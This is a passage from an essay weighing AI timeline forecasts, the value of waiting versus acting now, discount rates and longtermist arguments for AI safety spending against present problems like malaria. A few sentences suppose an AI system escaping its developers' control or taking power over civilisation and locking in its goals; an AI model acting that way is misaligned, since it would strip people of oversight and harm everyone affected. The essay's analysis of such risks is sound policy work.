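| | Before 2028 | By 2039 | After 2065, or never |
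|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 50% | 90% | 5% |
| Ord | 4% | 50% | 25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| Average with equal weights | 19% | 53% | 23% |
| Average with 60% of the weight on the first | 31% | 68% | 16% |

Someone who trusts the forecasters with the earliest dates three times as much as each of the others still ends up with a one-in-six chance that transformative AI arrives after 2065 or never. She would have to ignore the others almost completely to get a narrow range. Ord's conclusion therefore holds even if some experts deserve much more trust than others, although the average of their forecasts gives a much higher probability of arrival before 2028 than his own forecast does.

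The forecasters are not independent either. Eli Lifland, who led the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, was also one of Samotsvety's leaders, so two groups that seem separate share a member. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues supplemented their main model with several simple extrapolations, which mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because most of them rely on recent evidence about one company, Anthropic.

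If the errors of *n* forecasters all have the same size and a correlation of *ρ* with one another, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred experts are worth about two. A lack of independence is therefore a reason for a wider range than the spread of opinion suggests, because everyone may have missed the same thing.

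### When is a forecast too broad?

Ord's range of 3 to 100 years is wide, but it still commits him to claims that could prove wrong. It gives transformative AI at most a 10% chance of arriving in the next three years, while Lifland and colleagues give it about a 50% chance of arriving in the next year. If the forecasters who expect it soon are right, Ord will have been much too confident that they were wrong.

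The better test is whether a forecast changes when it should. A forecaster who would give the same range whatever happened isn't learning from the evidence, even if she sounds modest. If the three forecasts start with equal weights, as in the table, and 2027 passes without AI of this kind, the weights should change. Lifland and colleagues gave that outcome a 50% chance, Ord 96% and the panel 98%, so the weight on the first forecast should fall from a third to about a fifth, and the pooled chance that the AI arrives by 2039 should fall from 53% to 43%. If the AI does arrive in 2027, the weight on the first forecast should rise to 89%.

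The autumn's evidence should also have changed people's forecasts, though less dramatically. Someone might have put the chance that AI is about to automate AI research at 20%. If she thinks METR's findings were four times as likely in that case as otherwise, she should multiply her odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. She could reasonably use a smaller factor, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence, but not updating at all would be hard to defend.

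For now, a reasonable forecast would give a substantial chance to the next two or three years, put its median in the 2030s, and keep at least 10% for the period after 2065. This range is wide, but it rules out being 95% sure of either an early or a late arrival.

### Does capability or adoption set the pace?

All of this concerns what AI systems can do, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effect on civilisation. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be checked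 and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AGI could arrive in 2028 and the economy might not look transformed until much later.

The expert panel seems to share some of this view. In the summer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would follow if AI made rapid progress by 2030. In that case, the median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. At 5%, an economy doubles every 14 years instead of every 35. That is a huge change, but surprisingly mild for a world that has had machines as good as the best humans for twenty years. Many panelists also doubted that new drugs would do much in the near term against diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, because poverty and inadequate health systems would remain. Still, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least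 10%.

There is some evidence against a long delay. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even optimists forecast, which is hard to explain if organisations can't find uses for the technology. AI research may also be an exception, because the companies that build the systems also use them in their own research. They don't have to wait for hospitals or regulators to change, so AI could speed up its own development while most of the economy carries on much as before.

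The argument should therefore change some forecasts more than others. Forecasters have good reason to add years, perhaps many, to a date for AGI when they are predicting economic growth or the end of most office work. They have less reason to add years when estimating how soon AI could take over from humans, because a dangerous system might only need to exist inside one company.

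## Does doubt about the date weaken the case for acting now?

Widening an overconfident forecast of transformative AI adds probability to early dates as well as late ones. If AI could arrive in 2028 or in 2070, it may still seem sensible to spend this decade on problems we already have and return to AI when the date is clearer, but forecasters' overconfidence is not in itself a reason to do so.

A lognormal timeline shows how much. It treats the logarithm of the waiting time as a bell curve, which rules out negative waits and leaves a long tail of late dates. If the median wait is *m* years and the spread on the logarithmic scale is *σ*, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

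$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Here are two forecasters, one expecting a long wait and one a short wait, before and after each doubles her spread:

| Median wait | Spread *σ* | 80% range | Within 10 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.5 | 16 to 57 years | 1.4% | 79% |
| 30 years | 1.0 | 8 to 108 years | 14% | 66% |
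| 5 years | 0.5 | 2.6 to 9.5 years | 92% | 0.3% |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 1.4 to 18 years | 76% | 8% |

The forecaster who expected thirty years now has ten times as much reason to worry about the next decade, even though her median is still thirty. The forecaster who expected five years had almost ruled out a wait of more than twenty, and now has some reason to support work that takes decades. A spread of 1 isn't extreme, since Toby Ord's range of 3 to 100 years corresponds to about 1.4.

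### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for waiting in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both problems might be hundreds of years away, and "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that such fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on a "phantom" when they should be thinking about lost jobs.

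The date is the weak part of Ng's argument. He gave no calculation for "hundreds of years", and in the same written answer he admitted that nobody could predict when the next breakthrough would come. Someone who believes that should treat a wide range of dates as possible, including some early ones.

Ng's other claim is harder to answer. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas" from those of 2015, so anyone working on its safety then might have been studying the wrong kind of system. To some extent, this happened. In 2017 some safety researchers were working out how a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error, could pursue goals in the outside world instead of just its own reward signal. The leading systems of 2026 are language models. Companies do use reinforcement learning to train them, so that work wasn't wasted, but researchers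 who waited could study language models directly.

Research done later is also cheaper. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, asked how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. If safety research gets easier at anything like that rate, a funder could spend money on malaria now and later buy more safety research than the same amount would buy today.

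### Aliens, asteroids and fire alarms

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued for years against the claim that the danger is too distant to matter. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) imagined a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades, and argued that we would hardly tell it to call when it got here. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* also uses the scenario; in that version, according to TIME, the aliens email humanity and receive an out-of-office reply.

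In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell (2019) replied to Ng that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take to deflect it. Russell also thought Ng had the wrong Mars analogy. AI companies are already trying hard to build more capable systems, which Russell thought was more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

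These analogies show that distance in time alone is a poor reason not to act. They don't answer Ng's better argument, because we know when the asteroid will arrive and what physics governs it, so engineers who started early would at least be working on the right problem.

People can be concerned about AI without expecting superintelligence soon. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni reported that 67.5% of the researchers he had surveyed thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away, and took this as evidence that few of them saw it as a threat. Stuart Russell was among the 67.5%, and in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe pointed out that by the same logic we should ignore climate change (Dafoe and Russell, 2016).

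Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people who wait for a clearer sign before acting will never get one that everybody accepts. He cites a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded to the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks people held back mainly because they were afraid of looking foolish. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but only an alarm lets people leave without embarrassment. He expected AI to give plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because after every advance someone can argue that the task was easier than it looked.

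Yudkowsky also gives examples of people who were very close to a breakthrough and couldn't tell. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. We can't infer from two famous mistakes how often such statements are wrong, and Yudkowsky accepts that many people who said "fifty years" were right. He argues that forecasters feel the same way whether they are right or wrong.

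His prediction has held up so far. He imagined that shortly before the end, sceptics would protest that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and forecasters still disagree by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

However, a funder doesn't need everyone to agree. She can decide today which results would change her grants, such as a particular time horizon on METR's tasks, and act when she sees them. Yudkowsky suggests that people who would still rather wait imagine that everyone on Earth shared their probability and thought it right to act on it. If acting would then feel easy, doubt about the date wasn't the reason they hesitated.

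### What waiting is worth

Economists have a method for working out when it is better to wait, which goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it as a choice about a piece of land over two periods. In a version with invented numbers, clearing a forest for farming is irreversible and earns 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. Leaving the forest alone earns nothing in the first period, and in the second it turns out to be worth either 90 or nothing, with equal chances.

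If the owner had to decide for good today, she would clear the forest, because clearing it earns 60 and keeping it is worth 45 on average. But if she will know the forest's worth by the second period, she can wait, then keep it if it is worth 90 or clear it for 50 if it isn't. Waiting earns 70 on average, which is 10 more than clearing today.

Fisher defines the option value as the difference between choosing after the news and choosing on averages alone:

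$$E[\max(\text{keep},\text{clear})]-\max(E[\text{keep}],E[\text{clear}])=70-50=20.$$

The information is worth 20, and waiting for it costs the owner the 10 she would have earned by farming straight away. If she would learn nothing by waiting, the option value would be zero and she should clear the forest now. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise explains that delay gains nothing when we can't learn from it. It also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value was real but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

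The forest is a simple case because waiting also prevents the irreversible harm. With pollution and AI, the harm may happen while we wait. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that two kinds of irreversibility then have opposite effects. Money spent on prevention can't be recovered if the danger turns out to be small, which favours delay, while irreparable damage favours acting early.

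In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and ends emissions of a pollutant. Adopting it today is worth $0.5 billion more than never adopting it, but waiting ten years to learn how harmful the pollutant is would be worth $87 million more than adopting it today. If the pollutant disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million.

Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty can favour waiting. When he made the harm per ton more uncertain without changing its average, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million, because a government that waits avoids wasting $2 billion if the pollutant proves harmless. But the government in his example can still stop the emissions in year ten, after only ten years of damage, whereas some AI catastrophes would leave nobody to adopt a policy afterwards.

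### Lead time and notice

The same reasoning applies to preparing for AI. Suppose a safety programme costs 20, and there is a one-in-four chance that AI will prove dangerous in a way the programme would prevent, causing harm of 100. Starting now costs 20. If we wait until we know whether the danger is real, there is only a one-in-four chance that we will need the programme, so its expected cost is 5, provided we can still finish it in time. If we can't, the expected harm is a quarter of 100, or 25.

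More generally, let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the cost of the programme and *H* the harm. Let *q* be the chance that a programme begun after the news would finish too late. Starting now is better if

$$pqH>(1-p)C.$$

The left side is the expected harm from being late, and the right side is the money we expect to save by waiting. With these figures, we should start now if *q* is above 60%.

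In this formula, whether to start now depends on whether the work takes longer than the notice we get, not on the median date. If a software fix takes six months and we get a year's notice, we can wait even if we expect AI in 2029. If the work requires a new generation of researchers or an international treaty, five years' notice is too little even with a median of 2060. The date still sets one limit, since nobody should begin a twenty-year programme if they are sure AI will arrive in three years.

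If Yudkowsky is right that there will be no clear sign, we will have little notice, and *q* will be high for any slow work. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same trade-off in climate policy, where waiting can be best if we learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

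The calculation should also include Ng's argument that early work may be designed for the wrong machines. If early work has a 90% chance of suiting the systems that eventually arrive, and there is no second attempt, *q* must be above 70% to justify starting now. If the chance is 80% or less, starting now is never worthwhile at these figures. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, starting now can be worthwhile even with a 50% chance that early work is useful, as long as *q* is above 56%. Doubt about whether early work will help is therefore a serious reason to wait, and a more serious one than doubt about the date.

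That reason was stronger in 2015 than it is now. We have since learned a lot about what capable systems look like, and researchers can run experiments on them, though we still don't know when transformative AI will arrive. A new method could still make today's work obsolete, as Ng expected.

Decision-makers can also choose something between full commitment and doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, recommends considering a small trial, which lets a company learn about its own needs while leaving the larger decision open. The trial is worth paying for only if it makes the company more capable when that decision comes.

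In our example, suppose *q* is 80%, so waiting costs 25 and starting the whole programme costs 20. Spending 2 now on training a small team might cut *q* to 30%. The total expected cost would be 2 + 5 + 7.5 = 14.5, less than either option. Yudkowsky suggests a very small version of this for people who mean to work on AI safety later. Every six months, they should spend a couple of hours devising the best plan they can and publish it, however bad it is. Fortune (2016) reported that even Ng didn't object to other people forming committees on killer robots, though he didn't want to join one.

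### Are the risk estimates too unreliable to use?

All of this needs a figure for *p*, the chance that the danger is real. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI that is good enough for public policy. They argue that past frequencies don't help, because no past event is similar enough. Scientists can estimate the risk of rare, large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but AI risk depends on technology and politics that nobody can model in that way.

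Estimates of the risk rest on personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero.

A good track record can't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure of telling the two apart, we would need about a trillion forecasts scored by the Brier rule, or about a hundred million scored by the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.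 Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters, which would push the estimates up.

The thought experiment is convincing, but with the Brier score it works equally well in reverse. A forecaster who rounded every risk below 1% down to zero would lose exactly as much on average, so her complacency would be just as hard to detect. With the logarithmic rule, her error would be obvious as soon as something she called impossible happened, because the penalty would be infinite.

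Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, objected in a comment that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. They promised to argue the point in a later essay, so they may have an answer, but the unreliability of forecasts doesn't provide one.

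Another reply is that a decision rarely needs a precise figure. A reader of Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be to change a particular decision. The experts' median is eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but if a cheap measure is worth taking even at the lower figure, we don't need to know who is right. We might need to know when deciding on a halt to AI development, which would cost a great deal.

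Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reason to ask more of governments than of anyone else. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions must justify their forecasts. But they are objecting to coercion, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection therefore gives a foundation little reason to ignore AI when choosing its grants. It also doesn't apply to most timelines, since they think clearly defined AI milestones can be usefully forecast.

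They still want governments to act, and they favour policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Preparing for economic disruption is one, and Ng also thought job losses deserved more attention. Measuring how AI changes the way people do their jobs is another, and it would help governments notice sooner if they were wrong. Protecting hospital computers from intruders would also help whatever the risk of extinction, because criminals already attack them.

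Englander says policies should also help if the risk is high. Retraining schemes and secure hospitals would do little against an AI system whose developers had lost control of it. Research on keeping such systems under control comes closer to meeting both conditions, since companies need AI that follows instructions even if the risk is low. Some of that research will take years, so governments would have to fund it before they knew whether they needed it.

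## How can an uncertain future catastrophe be weighed against a present problem?

Governments often compare unlike benefits by converting them into money. To judge a safety rule, US agencies multiply the number of deaths it is expected to prevent by the "value of a statistical life". They estimate this value from what people pay to avoid small risks, or from the extra wages they want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, which is close to the figure US agencies use.

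We can value a programme against AI catastrophe in the same way. Suppose it would cut the chance that everyone in the United States dies by 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 340 million, that would prevent 340,000 expected deaths. At $13 million per death prevented, the programme would be worth about $4.4 trillion.

The catastrophe might be thirty years away, though, and agencies count later benefits for less. They have used discount rates of 2%, 3% and 7% a year, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025). In trillions of dollars, the benefit at the lowest and highest of these rates is

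$$\frac{4.42}{1.02^{30}}\approx 2.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4.42}{1.07^{30}}\approx 0.6.$$

If the programme has only a 10% chance of cutting the risk by that much, the figures fall to about $240 billion and $58 billion. A programme that costs $400 billion today would need a 16% chance of success to break even at the 2% discount rate and a 69% chance at 7%. Two officials who agree about AI and both give the programme a 25% chance of success could therefore make opposite decisions because they use different discount rates.

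Using a single date can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 5, 30 or 100 years. At a 7% discount rate, the average benefit is $1.2 trillion, twice the benefit calculated for 30 years alone, because most of it comes from the 5-year case. At 2%, the average is close to the 30-year figure. An official who discounts heavily and uses only the median date will therefore undervalue the programme, provided it could be ready within five years.

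### What the discount rate is made of

Economists usually derive the rate from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's work in 1928:

$$r=\delta+\eta g.$$

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and *η* measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. A dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2. Pure time preference, *δ*, is the yearly markdown we apply to a benefit only because it comes later. With growth of 2%, *η* = 2 and *δ* = 1%, the discount rate is 5%. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change used growth of about 1.3%, *η* = 1 and *δ* = 0.1%, which gives 1.4%.

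The growth term is a good reason to discount money, since our successors will probably be richer than we are. It is a much weaker reason to discount lives, because richer people also pay more to avoid dying. If the value of a statistical life rises by *ηg* a year, that rise cancels the growth term and leaves a discount rate of *δ*. With *δ* = 1%, the benefit in our example is worth $3.3 trillion, compared with $1.0 trillion at 5%.

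Much of the dispute is therefore about *δ*. Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to care less about people because they live later. A death in 2056 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. Other economists reply that people are impatient, that an elected government should respect this, and that a *δ* of zero could require the present generation to make enormous sacrifices for later generations.

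Even people on Ramsey's side usually accept one reason for a small *δ*, which is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit. Stern's 0.1% stood for a yearly chance of extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks it was at least ten times too high, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*. Such small differences hardly matter for a few decades, but they matter a great deal over centuries:

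| Delay | Value at 0.1% | Value at 2% | Value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | $4.3 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| 100 years | $4.0 trillion | $0.6 trillion | $5 billion |
| 300 years | $3.3 trillion | $12 billion | $6,800 |

At a 7% discount rate, saving 340,000 people three centuries from now is worth about as much today as a used car. Few people would defend that conclusion, but agencies apply the same rate to ordinary regulations.

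Someone who can't decide between Stern's rate and Ng's shouldn't simply average the two. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is 0.005% at Stern's rate and 37% at Ng's, which is a tenth of Stern's. If both rates are equally credible, the chance is about 18%, which corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.017%. This is closer to Ng's rate because nearly all of the combined chance of survival comes from the possibility that the lower rate is correct.

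### Counting only people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They consider a ten-year programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and think it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

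An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine, since the world has fewer than nine billion people. The programme would therefore save at least 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses. Discounting at 7% for the full ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. If the programme instead cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, and each life is valued at $11.8 million with a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are over twenty times the cost.

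The weak point in the argument is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and suggesting that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one of them. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would still pay for itself if it cut the risk by only 0.06 percentage points.

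AI safety and governance are also a small part of the programme, accounting for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise. Most of the rest is for pandemic measures, which would probably be worth their cost even if they only made another COVID-19 less likely, so they don't depend on a forecast of anything unprecedented. The AI measures do depend on such a forecast, but on the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk by one in 65,000.

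The Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He then asks how much a selfish person would pay to reduce a one-time risk of extinction. If *s* is the best share of income to spend, then

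$$\frac{s}{1-s}=e\times R\times L,$$

where *R* is the risk, *L* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and *e* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries deliberately low figures. With *e* = 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

His full model lets *e* change with spending. In the baseline case the risk is 1% and comes due in ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Here is what happens when he changes one assumption at a time:

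| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk comes due in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with the uncertain figures drawn at random. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

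That is a serious limitation, because forecasters disagree about those things. If we spread the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI (3% from experts and 0.38% from superforecasters) evenly over the century, the risk for the next decade is about 0.4% by the experts' forecast and 0.05% by the superforecasters'. With everything else at its baseline, Jones's equations then give spending of about 5% of GDP for the experts and nothing for the superforecasters. The zero may be too low, since the first few research projects may be much better value than the average one. But we can't use Jones's model to settle how much to spend while the risk is in dispute.

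Concern for people alive now doesn't always favour caution either. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks what risk of extinction people would accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. If *η* is 1, they would accept a 33% risk. If it is 2 or 3, they would accept 2% or less, because at those values further wealth means little to people who are already rich. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even people with *η* = 3 would accept about 25%, because a selfish person cares about the total chance of dying, whether from disease or AI.

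### Counting everyone who might ever live

Longtermists think most of what is at stake lies beyond the present generation. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our most important decisions is their effect on the far future, from about a century onwards. They estimate that at least 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) people are still to come, allowing for settlement of other planets and conscious digital minds. Because some readers will find this far-fetched, they repeat their calculations with 10¹⁸ people and with 10¹⁴, roughly the number if humanity stays on Earth for a million years.

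They compare several projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000. Here is the expected number of lives saved for every $100:

| Project | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term benefits only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
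| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only AI safety beats bednets in every column, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide the estimate. They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. In Jones's baseline, $1 billion would prevent about 0.001%, some 800 times less. Both figures are guesses, though some gap makes sense because Jones was modelling trillions of dollars of spending rather than a well-chosen first billion.

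If their AI estimate counts only the eight billion people now alive, spending $1 billion to cut the risk by 0.001 percentage points saves 80,000 lives. That is $12,500 per life, so bednets are about three times as good. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $1,250 per life, and AI safety is about three times as good as bednets. A philanthropist who cares only about living people could therefore choose either, depending on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can establish.

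Time preference can also reverse the longtermist result. Suppose 10¹⁴ future lives are spread evenly over a million years. If *δ* is 1%, they count for only as much as ten billion lives today, and $100 spent on AI safety does less good than $100 spent on bednets. If *δ* is 0.1%, they count for as much as a hundred billion, and spending on AI safety does more good.

### Can anyone influence the far future?

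Saving humanity this century achieves little in the long run if something else destroys it in the next. David Thorstad builds an objection on this in *High risk, low reward*. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. If we survive this century, the expected value of that century and all later ones is

$$v+(1-r)v+(1-r)^2v+\dots=\frac{v}{r}.$$

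A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises our chance of surviving by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth one extra century, whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%. That could still be very valuable, but it is far less than 10²⁴ lives.

The result changes if later centuries are better than this one. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the project is worth *fv*/*r*. A 10% cut in the risk is then worth half a century if *r* is 20%, and fifty centuries if *r* is 0.2%. This is awkward for people who think the danger is very high, because a higher risk makes the same percentage cut less valuable.

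Longtermists can avoid this problem if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century is worth about a thousand further centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about twenty. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only about 0.4 centuries. Thorstad considers the idea of a temporary "time of perils" poorly supported. Greaves and MacAskill describe one way such a period could end, though not necessarily well. An AI system that controlled civilisation could copy itself indefinitely and keep its goals for as long as civilisation lasted, so decisions made when it took power might be permanent.

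In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) treats the problem as one of prediction. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on preventing an existential catastrophe. He cautiously assumes that the spending on prevention lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in fifty trillion. Its benefit lasts only until a later event cancels it, such as another catastrophe that would have destroyed humanity anyway.

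In the version of Tarsney's model where humanity settles space, prevention is the better choice if the chance of such an event is below about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% a century. We can't test a forecast like that because, as Tarsney observes, nobody has a data set of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead. He finds that longtermism holds up well if we are willing to act on tiny chances of astronomical benefits, but that otherwise it may depend on claims about the future that are plausible though far from obvious.

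A defender of longtermism can reply that Thorstad's constant risk is itself too confident. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to assign either a very high or a very low probability to humanity's surviving for a billion years. This reply has force, because even a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one makes a 10% cut in a 20% risk worth about 200 centuries. However, almost all of that value comes from the 1% chance, so the calculation won't persuade anyone who distrusts estimates that depend on a small chance of a very large benefit.

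Governments have a separate reason to avoid the argument. Shulman and Thornley note that if extinction is overwhelmingly bad, a state should reduce its probability almost regardless of the harm to its present citizens, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies. Voters wouldn't accept this. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments instead spend what citizens are willing to give. They think that if each American would pay $5 a year to protect the long-term future, the resulting $1.65 billion a year would be enough to build large refuges.

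### The case for present problems

People who work on present health problems such as malaria know roughly what their money buys. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that vitamin A supplements saved a life for about $3,000, so $1 million would save more than 300 people. These estimates involve a good deal of judgement too, but they start from trials that compared people who received the treatment with people who didn't.

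A health charity can also discover its mistakes. If families don't use their nets, a survey will show it, and the charity can change how it distributes them. A funder of AI safety gets much less feedback. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, there was a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe this century even without her billion dollars, so if none happens, she will learn almost nothing about whether the money helped. She can check whether a research project met its technical goals, but she still has to guess how far meeting them reduced the risk.

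The comparison also depends on what we owe people who are suffering now. Greaves and MacAskill think strong longtermism is compatible with many moral theories, including ones that don't just add up benefits, but Heikkinen (2022) disputes this in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*. On an anti-aggregative view, many small benefits to different people can't add up to outweigh one person's urgent need, so preventing a thousand headaches wouldn't justify letting a child die.

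The anti-aggregative objection holds that many people's small claims can't add up to outweigh one person's serious need. How it applies to AI depends on whether we look at risks or outcomes. A safety programme might reduce each person's chance of dying by one in 100,000, which looks trivial next to the need of a child with malaria. But if the catastrophe happened, each victim would lose as much as a child who dies of malaria. The objection is therefore strongest against appeals to people who may never exist, and weaker when a programme protects billions of people who are already alive.

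### The optimizer's curse

Ranking projects by estimated value also tends to favor speculative ones, even if nobody is biased, because their estimates have larger errors. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will tend to pick one she has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three projects are all worth zero, and the estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the funder should expect the project she picks to be worth 0.85 less than she estimated.

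The disappointment is smaller when the projects' true values differ. If they are one unit apart, the funder picks the best project 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler first reported that average as 0.22 because of an error in their simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

The curse favours the projects we know least about, because large errors produce the most impressive estimates. The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what we would have expected before studying the project, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. With bell curves,

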